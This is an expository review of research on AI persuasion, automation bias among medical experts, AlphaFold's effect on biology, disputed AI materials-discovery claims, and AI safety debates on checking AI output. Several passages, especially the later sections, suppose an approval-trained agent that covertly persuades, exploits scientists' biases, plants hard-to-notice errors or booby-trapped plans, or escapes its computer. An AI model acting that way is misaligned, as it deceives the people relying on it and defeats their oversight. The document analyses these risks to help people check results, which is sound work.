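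Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62% when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was more than 12 points lower. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature maximized would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of the average of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

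The evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better than accurate claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were also no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that inaccurate claims appear because a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

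Accurate facts can persuade people. The Science Media Centre described an experiment in which 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months, and fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of pushing an AI to be more persuasive. An agent trained on readers' approval could therefore become less accurate even if nothing rewarded false statements.

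### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

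The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. They began to use more facts, but their effect rose only to 9.7 points, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

Limiting the AI to human message length and speed made much more difference. Debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings for enjoyment or for feeling understood.

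Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims added as much as true ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot. For a scientific AI, this matters more than the contest with debaters, because it suggests that false claims can be as persuasive as true ones when readers don't check.

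### Eight weeks of covert argument

These conversations all had a willing audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that argued without announcing it. They built their own chatbot, had people in three American states use it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

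Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a basic income, the shifts would have been about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

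Most of the covert group received very little persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of participants in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But low exposure doesn't explain everything, since the estimated effect on people who received a covert argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

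A smaller, earlier test in the same study suggests that covert persuasion by a research agent could work better than the eight-week campaign did. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the campaign, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

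That situation is much closer to a scientist's. The basic-income chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its subject, whereas a person who asks an agent to assess a drug target has already raised the subject and wants several pages about it. The two tests used different topics and comparison groups, so the ratio of five is only rough. Still, the main obstacle to covert persuasion in ordinary chat largely disappears when the reader has asked for a report. Recognising persuasion also gave people little protection, since those who had the open conversation knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them and their views still shifted.

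### Reading instead of talking

A report is probably less persuasive than a conversation because it can't respond to the reader. In the *Science* study, some participants only read a 200-word message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than its written message did, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the written messages, which take about a minute to read, moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations did.

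The wider literature is less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight studies of single messages and four studies of conversation, but with so few studies it could easily have missed a real difference.

Deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation, according to a 2025 finding by Danry and colleagues cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

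Most of the effect fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the contests with human persuaders and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. How much this fading protects scientists depends on how soon they act. A biologist who orders materials the next morning does so before the effect has faded. A funding panel that meets in six months may have forgotten most of the argument, but the effect could still carry over if the first laboratory has started work by then and the panel treats that as a reason to continue.

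### Questions with a right answer

AI-written arguments can also mislead people on factual questions, which, unlike political opinions, have right answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a quiz that paid participants for correct answers. Each question had two options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right one or the wrong one at random. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

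The researchers banned participants from searching the web, which removed the easiest defence. Some participants still noticed when the AI was wrong. After they had stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer despite its arguments, the rate at which they followed it on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They used the questions they could answer to judge its advice on the others.

Scientists can do the same, and many do when they first try a new tool. But this defence works only if the system is equally unreliable on both kinds of question. If training had favoured errors that the reader wouldn't notice, the early tests would go well and increase the reader's trust.

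In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice between two investment funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Disclosing who made an agent and what they stand to gain may therefore do little on its own to reduce the agent's influence.

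Even an answer with no argument can change beliefs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compared 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people saw an AI's recommendation. Beliefs changed more when the recommendation contradicted an extreme belief than when it contradicted an intermediate one. Bayes' rule predicts the reverse. If someone thinks the AI is right three times in four, a contrary recommendation should reduce a confidence of 95% to about 86%, but a confidence of 50% to 25%. People who report 95% confidence may often be less sure than that. Whatever the reason, strong opinions protected people less than Bayes' rule predicts, and a ranked list with no commentary could have the same effect.

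### From opinions to actions

The uptake assumption requires people to act, but most of these experiments only asked for opinions. An outside expert told Science Media Centre Spain that a related study of voters had the same limitation, because it did not measure whether anyone voted differently.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did measure actions, by having models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. People who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the 2026 contest with professional canvassers, the canvassers raised donations to a children's charity by 6.6% of a £1 bonus, and the AI by 21.3%.

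But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second, although a moderate correlation could have gone undetected because the first compared only 15 versions and the second only eight. Providing facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but was the least effective at getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of every strategy.

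Opinions moved most among people who disagreed, while actions increased most among people who already agreed. A scientist who asks an agent which experiment to run next is in the second group, because they already intend to run one and the agent only has to influence which. The opinion studies may therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily it could do that. People also probably think harder before committing to six months of laboratory work than before signing a petition or giving away part of £1.

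### What carries over to scientists

The participants in all of these persuasion experiments were members of the public, and few trials have tested whether an AI can persuade experts about their own subject. The nearest evidence comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers.

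The scientists gave weak hypotheses low ratings, whereas AI judges with the same instructions rated almost everything as fairly good. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even after the researchers controlled for how good the scientists thought the hypotheses were. But the models weren't trying to persuade anyone and gave no arguments for their hypotheses, so these ratings show how scientists judge hypotheses when they are under no pressure to accept them.

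Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and ones that resembled their own work, even though they found the latter less novel. This suggests that a system selected for how often scientists adopt its suggestions would learn to offer such hypotheses. It could exploit the preference for familiar ideas without stating anything false, by presenting the direction it favoured as a natural extension of the reader's own work.

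Knowing more about an issue seems to protect people from persuasion, though perhaps not by much. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, and the figures measure only the AI's lead over human persuaders, so they are only weak evidence about experts. People are also harder to persuade when they hold firm opinions. Scientific American reported that chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump shifted the views of more than 2,000 American adults by only a couple of points. A structural biologist asked to doubt that proteins are chains of amino acids would surely move less than that. But people consult a research agent about open questions, on which even an expert may have no settled view.

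Two other differences between the experiments and scientific work make the experiments understate the risk. Most participants used an unfamiliar chatbot, and even those in the eight-week study had used theirs for only four weeks beforehand, while a scientist may have used the same agent successfully for a year. Participants also had little reason to want the claim to be true, whereas a scientist may badly want a hypothesis to work. The best reason to expect less influence in science is that scientists can test claims. The experiments provide almost no evidence about how much this protects them, because participants had only a few minutes and no laboratory.

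### Whether dense facts would persuade experts

The most effective strategy in the opinion experiments was to make many factual claims. Scientific reports also consist mostly of factual claims, but the experiments don't show that an agent's report would be especially persuasive, or that a longer report would persuade more.

The gain per claim falls as a report makes more claims, so the figure of 0.3 points per claim can't simply be extrapolated to long reports. If it could, a report with 200 claims would move its reader by 60 points. In the contests with debaters, the slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and moved opinions by nearly 10 points, while the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims and moved opinions by only another 4 points. Most scientific reports already make so many claims that an agent could not persuade readers much more by making its report longer. Neither study varied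 the number of claims directly. Both varied the instructions, the model or the speed, any of which could also have changed the quality of the arguments.

How well expertise protects a reader depends on why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons, which their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little evidence, in which case experts should be harder to persuade, because the many claims they already know add nothing. Readers may instead treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, a mistake that experts might avoid in their own field but not in a neighbouring one. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Expertise would offer the least protection in this third case, since experts also find some arguments especially convincing.

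A scientific report also gives readers more to check than a chat about housing policy does, because they could look up each claim. This makes a report with many false claims easy to catch. If 30% of the claims were false, as in the estimate for a maximally persuasive model, a reader who checked five at random would find at least one false claim 83% of the time. If only one claim out of forty were false, the same check would miss it 87.5% of the time. In these experiments, the more persuasive models made many errors throughout the text as they tried to include more facts. A system that chose its errors to get past readers would have reason to make very few, and would surround them with true claims.

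## How scientists respond to results from AI

A structure predictor's output contains no argument, so the persuasion experiments are a poor guide to how scientists respond to it. Scientists might act on a coordinate or a score simply because a capable machine produced it. This is over-reliance if the available evidence should have led them to reject or test the result. Most controlled studies of over-reliance come from medicine, where researchers can give professionals wrong advice about cases whose answers are already known.

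### Wrong advice with no argument attached

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without. In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one place where there was no aneurysm.

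Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience were certain that the places the AI wrongly marked as aneurysms were normal in 63% of readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. For three board-certified radiologists, the rate fell from 60% to 47%, and for three specialist neuroradiologists it stayed at 63%. The false marks also led the residents to recommend a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. But the residents found all of the real aneurysms with the AI, compared with 69% without it.

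Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A result can therefore change what professionals do without changing what they believe, and the uptake assumption only requires that they act on it. The study probably encouraged reliance on the AI, because the radiologists first saw five examples of correct marks and were told to look at the AI's marks before the original scan.

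An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects, even among experts. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each fall comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

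People may also move part of the way towards a machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After a two-week break, the participants estimated again, this time with an AI's figure and some visual explanation of how it had counted on the screen. They gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. The final estimate was about 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure was 10 points higher, and about 5.5 points higher when the person's own earlier estimate was 10 points higher.

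The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, the AI was wrong about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a DNA test, and a participant who had been right changed to the wrong answer. In 29 others, a participant who had been wrong changed to the right answer. A ten-second time limit did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the errors in those estimates larger, at 28 points on average instead of 19. Some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary from day to day. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many.

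### When experts give up a right answer

The rate of over-reliance depends heavily on which cases researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

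These 93 readings are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they seem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 went from right to wrong, while 477 readings across the whole trial went from wrong to right. But pathologists had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings, counting the 12 and all 27 that did not match the AI. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, the pathologist switched to the AI's answer at least 31% of the time (12 of 39).

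The other 81 readings are a problem for anyone who relies on expert review, because the AI and the pathologists often failed on the same cases. The pathologist's opinion was therefore a weak check when the AI was wrong.

Experts can also be right to overrule an AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. This count excludes AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted. Using the AI also raised agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that increase may come from more of them being right, but radiologists who have all seen the same advice also give less independent second opinions.

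Training in how to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

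Professional experience seems to help. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of seniority among 20 radiology residents. But the protection ranges from nearly complete in the aneurysm study to partial in the mammogram study. One plausible reason is that experience helps most when experts can see the answer for themselves. A neuroradiologist can look at the artery under a false mark, but a biologist would need to do an experiment to check a predicted protein structure.

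People may also over-rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs of the chatbot's influence in doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but an average over many consultations could hide a few bad decisions, and the researchers had not planted errors for the doctors to catch.

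In all of these studies, the errors were either accidents or chosen by the researchers. The rates therefore show how often experts accept fairly ordinary wrong answers. Experts might more often accept errors that a system had selected to be convincing.

### What a high confidence score is worth

A biologist who has only a predicted structure must decide how far to trust its confidence scores. The best-known test of those scores for AlphaFold 2 is *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger and colleagues, 2023), which compared predictions with X-ray measurements of the same proteins. It used 102 maps of electron density, which show where the atoms are in a crystal and were computed without reference to the published structures. On average, the predictions fitted the maps much less well (a correlation of 0.56) than the published structures did (0.86).

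They also measured how far the central atom of each amino acid lay from its position in the published structure. For comparison, they made this measurement between pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of atoms off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
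| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Pairs of experimental structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

An error of 2 Å is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms and can ruin an attempt to fit a drug into a protein. In a protein of 300 amino acids that all score above 90, about 30 would be off by that much on average. They would cluster, because one misplaced loop or lobe moves many atoms together.

The side chains, which often carry out a protein's chemistry, also had errors. Among amino acids that scored at least 70, 7% had side chains that clearly contradicted the measurements, compared with 2% in the pairs of experimental structures. The rate was also 7% (53 of 733) among the amino acids that biologists had singled out in their papers, so a high score is no more reliable for the parts of a protein that biologists care about most.

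Terwilliger and colleagues note that pLDDT is as likely to be too low as too high, so none of this means that the scores were misleading. Scientists over-rely on them when they treat "very high confidence" as "correct", since about one atom in ten at that level is well out of place.

AlphaFold 3 introduced another kind of error. Its developers, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), reported in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model can predict orderly structure in regions that have no fixed shape. It usually gives those regions very low confidence scores, so readers who ignore the scores are more likely to be misled by this error.

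### Where the scores send biologists

Zakharova, a philosopher, claims that most users build on AlphaFold structures without testing them first, but her claim is not based on a survey. She adds, fairly, that confirming every structure would be impractical and would defeat the purpose of using AlphaFold. Determining one structure by experiment can cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Skipping the experiment is over-reliance only when a decision depends on a detail that AlphaFold may well have predicted wrongly.

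Mohnen and Gans studied how AlphaFold 2 changed the experiments biologists do. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated the share of amino acids that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. They checked whether proteins with a larger share gained more experimental structures after the predictions came out, adjusting for earlier differences between proteins that could have led to different trends.

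The rate of new experimental structures rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold covered completely. For proteins that already had a structure, the rate of further structures rose by 64%, but first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase. When biologists did solve a protein for the first time, it was more often a close relative of one already solved. Biologists also produced more structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer showing entirely new folds.

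High confidence therefore did not simply discourage experiments. A predicted structure makes some experiments easier, and those experiments may expose errors in the prediction. Predictions for proteins whose structures nobody has solved did not get this extra scrutiny, even though biologists have the least other evidence about those proteins.

Other researchers see scientists exploring more widely. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), Hill and Stein found that the overall rate of experimental structure determination had hardly changed, but that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure had increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) examines 245,396 experimental structures and finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

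These results conflict less than they seem to. A biologist can use a predicted structure to study an unfamiliar protein without ever determining its structure by experiment, so research can spread to new proteins without an increase in first experimental structures. The results also measure different things, since one concerns the end of a long decline across the whole field and the other compares well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. The findings on prediction confidence are consistent. The shift to novel proteins was concentrated on those with high-confidence predictions, and NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports little evidence that experimenters moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts less accurately.

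AlphaFold is the clearest evidence that data alone can influence scientists. It gave biologists coordinates and confidence scores, with no recommendation about what to study, and they changed which experiments they did. Training fitted the scores to the accuracy of the predictions, and nothing selected them for their effect on biologists' choices. Accuracy tends to be higher where biologists had already done more work.

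### The disputed materials of 2023

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that seemed to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of inorganic materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. They considered about 381,000 of them stable enough to be promising. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders to make materials that computers had predicted. They reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

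The A-Lab tested each powder it made by shining X-rays through it, and software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target material. But Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues identified two main causes of the errors. The automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not reliable enough, and the predictions ignored disorder. A prediction might give each of two similar metals its own fixed positions in the crystal, which makes the compound look new. In a real sample, the two metals may share the same positions at random, and that disordered compound may have been known for decades. They judged that this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the claimed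 successes. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

The dispute over GNoME was more about what counts as a discovery. Merchant and colleagues reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

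Nobody has suggested that either system, or its developers, meant to mislead anyone. The A-Lab's results still got past its own tests and the journal's reviewers, because the measurement was real but the software interpreted it poorly. Specialists in crystal structure found the problem within months by reinterpreting the X-ray patterns, which they could do because the laboratory had published the data. The errors might have lasted much longer in a less prominent paper, or in one without the patterns.

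### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI might also change which questions scientists ask. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957. A second model turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.

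To measure breadth, they took batches of papers and calculated

extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the position of a paper and *c* is the average position of the batch. The extent is therefore the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. It was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also less connected to one another, with 22% less of what Hao and colleagues call follow-on engagement. Meanwhile, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so individuals have a strong incentive to adopt it even if the field as a whole becomes narrower.

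Measuring breadth by the farthest paper makes the result sensitive to outliers, but a second measure, of how evenly papers are spread across topics, also showed more concentration. A larger problem is that the cause is unclear. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI was concentrated on topics with plenty of data, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their sample was older machine learning, which cannot work without data. A geologist who picks a question because a suitable data set exists is influenced by the tool's data requirements, not by its output.

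Systems that propose hypotheses can influence the choice more directly. Bao and colleagues found that language models hardly ever propose that something has no effect. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of the papers, and all 26 models did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Scientists' preferences could make this worse. When they decided whether to pursue an AI's hypothesis, its apparent likelihood of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty.

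Bao and colleagues also found that, across 39 million papers, the share containing no statement of a null result or hypothesis rose after ChatGPT came out. The timing alone does not show that ChatGPT caused the rise. If it did, this is probably because models learned from a literature that already favoured positive results, not because anything selected their suggestions for an effect on scientists.

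*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three illusions that might keep scientists from noticing such changes. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. They may also think the tool is neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who made it and produced its data.

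AlphaFold could create the first illusion, since it predicts structures without revealing any principle of folding that a biologist could learn. The findings of Hao and colleagues are what one would expect from the second illusion. But Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual, and counts of papers and structures do not measure what scientists believe they understand. A biologist may know that AlphaFold has drawn her towards familiar proteins and think the benefits justify it.

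### Predictions as authority

An AI's prediction may influence even people who have not seen it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the person chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

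In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only the second box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had set the contents. In the second experiment, more than 40% did so with an AI, compared with about 15% with a random process. Exchanging messages with the AI beforehand made no significant difference.

Some philosophers argue that taking one box can be rational, because people should treat their own choice as evidence of what the predictor has done. On that view, someone who thinks the AI is right with probability *p* expects 3*p* dollars from one box and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) from both, so one box is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Participants, who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy, estimated it at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both. Even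 this reasoning, then, did not justify taking only one box for the typical participant.

Predictions from human experts had a stronger effect than predictions from AI. In a third experiment, participants read about everyday situations with the same structure, such as a job interview. They gave up the guaranteed benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. People seem to defer to whatever they regard as a good predictor, and some participants thought a human expert was a more appropriate source than an AI. If a laboratory is concerned about the authority of an AI's forecasts, it should be at least as concerned about the authority of a senior colleague's forecasts.

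The participants were online volunteers, and choosing a box for a dollar is very different from choosing a research project. The closest parallel in science would be an agent that forecasts what a laboratory will do, such as finish or abandon a project. Familiarity with AI might not help scientists in that case, since participants who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw after each one whether the AI had been right. For some people, it predicted every time that they would take both boxes, and for the rest, that they would take only one. In the first group, the share who took both boxes rose over the rounds, which made the prediction more accurate. Accuracy across all participants rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the prediction for each person never changed. The people had adapted to the AI, but someone who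 looked only at the results might have thought that the AI was learning about them.

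## How to check a result without trusting the system

Experts often accept a wrong result when they only read or look at it, so whether the error is missed depends on what else people do before they act on the result. They might repeat a measurement, rerun the code or have a computer check a proof. AI safety researchers disagree about how much these checks could protect against a powerful system.

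### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, June 2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good", because an AGI would consider options they never thought of and its output would act on a world that nobody fully understands. He compares people reading that output to people in the thirteenth century with accurate drawings of an air conditioner, who could not work out why the air comes out cold because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He also argues that if people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan, that AI would be much weaker than people in that field.

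Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately taking control from humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in almost every field of research and development, it is much easier to check a solution than to produce one. An engineer can test a graphics chip without being able to design it, and even a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they would never have had.

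For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a fair amount of trial and error by hand. But anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication, no matter who found it or why.

Checking a result can also be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The writer can keep to simple patterns that are sure to stop, while the checker has to handle any program. The task is easier if the checker can reject programs that don't come with a proof that they stop. Scientists can similarly ask an AI for results in a form that is easy to test.

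John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, objected that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who hires a programmer may check that the software runs but never think to ask whether anyone else could modify it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess was that he and Christiano disagree mainly about whether checking is generally easy.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map contained an honest mistake that mathematicians missed for eleven years. Some of Christiano's readers pointed out that an error designed to escape notice could be much harder to find. Christiano answered that it would be harder to build a chip that only seems useful than to build a useful one, and that recognising a good argument against the fake would be easier than making the fake.

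His answer is convincing for chips, because engineers can run a chip as often as they like before anyone depends on it. It is weaker for a plan that people can carry out only once. For a particular result, it therefore matters most whether, before acting on it, someone can test it against something the system cannot affect.

### Plans that are hard to invent and plans that hide a trap

An AI safety researcher imagined asking an AI for a "nanobot plan", or instructions for building microscopic robots. Even if people could thoroughly understand a real plan that they weren't clever enough to invent, the AI might instead return a booby trap that looks like one. The researcher doubted that people could tell the difference, and concluded that they would need good reason to believe the AI was really trying to design nanobots.

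A demonstration is a good test of a plan that was merely hard to invent, since people can build one robot and see whether it works. It is unlikely to expose a trap, because whoever designed the trap would have made sure the demonstration went well. To find a trap, people have to look for effects that nobody asked for, and they can never be sure they have looked everywhere.

How much effort that search deserves depends on the knowledge and selection assumptions. A structure predictor has no known reason to hide anything, so biologists can concentrate on accidental errors. If training rewarded an agent for approval, its users should also check the places readers normally skip. The same researcher also said that the AI might break out of its computer while still working on the plan, a danger that no inspection of the plan would catch.

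### Six kinds of result

The table lists results from easiest to hardest to check. The costs are rough estimates for a single result and vary a lot between fields.

| Result | Independent check | Rough cost | What the check misses | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run it through a second checker and have a person read the formal statement | Minutes of computing for most proofs, a large server for a huge one, plus hours to weeks of reading | A subtle difference between the formal statement and the intended one | The code doesn't compile, or a reader notices that the statement is wrong |
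| Protein structure | Measure the structure, or test one feature of it | $100,000 to $300,000 for the whole structure, far less for one feature | Shapes that the protein takes in other conditions | The prediction doesn't fit the measurements |
| Candidate molecule | Make it and test it | Hundreds to thousands of dollars, and a few weeks | Effects outside the test, such as toxicity | It does nothing in the test, or causes harm years later |
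| Data analysis | Repeat it from the raw data, then on data the agent never saw | Hours to days, plus the cost of any new data | Faults in how people collected the data | The numbers differ, or the effect disappears |
| Literature synthesis | Read the cited papers and run a separate search | Minutes per claim, and days for the search | Papers that neither search found, and errors that the papers share | A source doesn't support the claim. Omissions may never show. |
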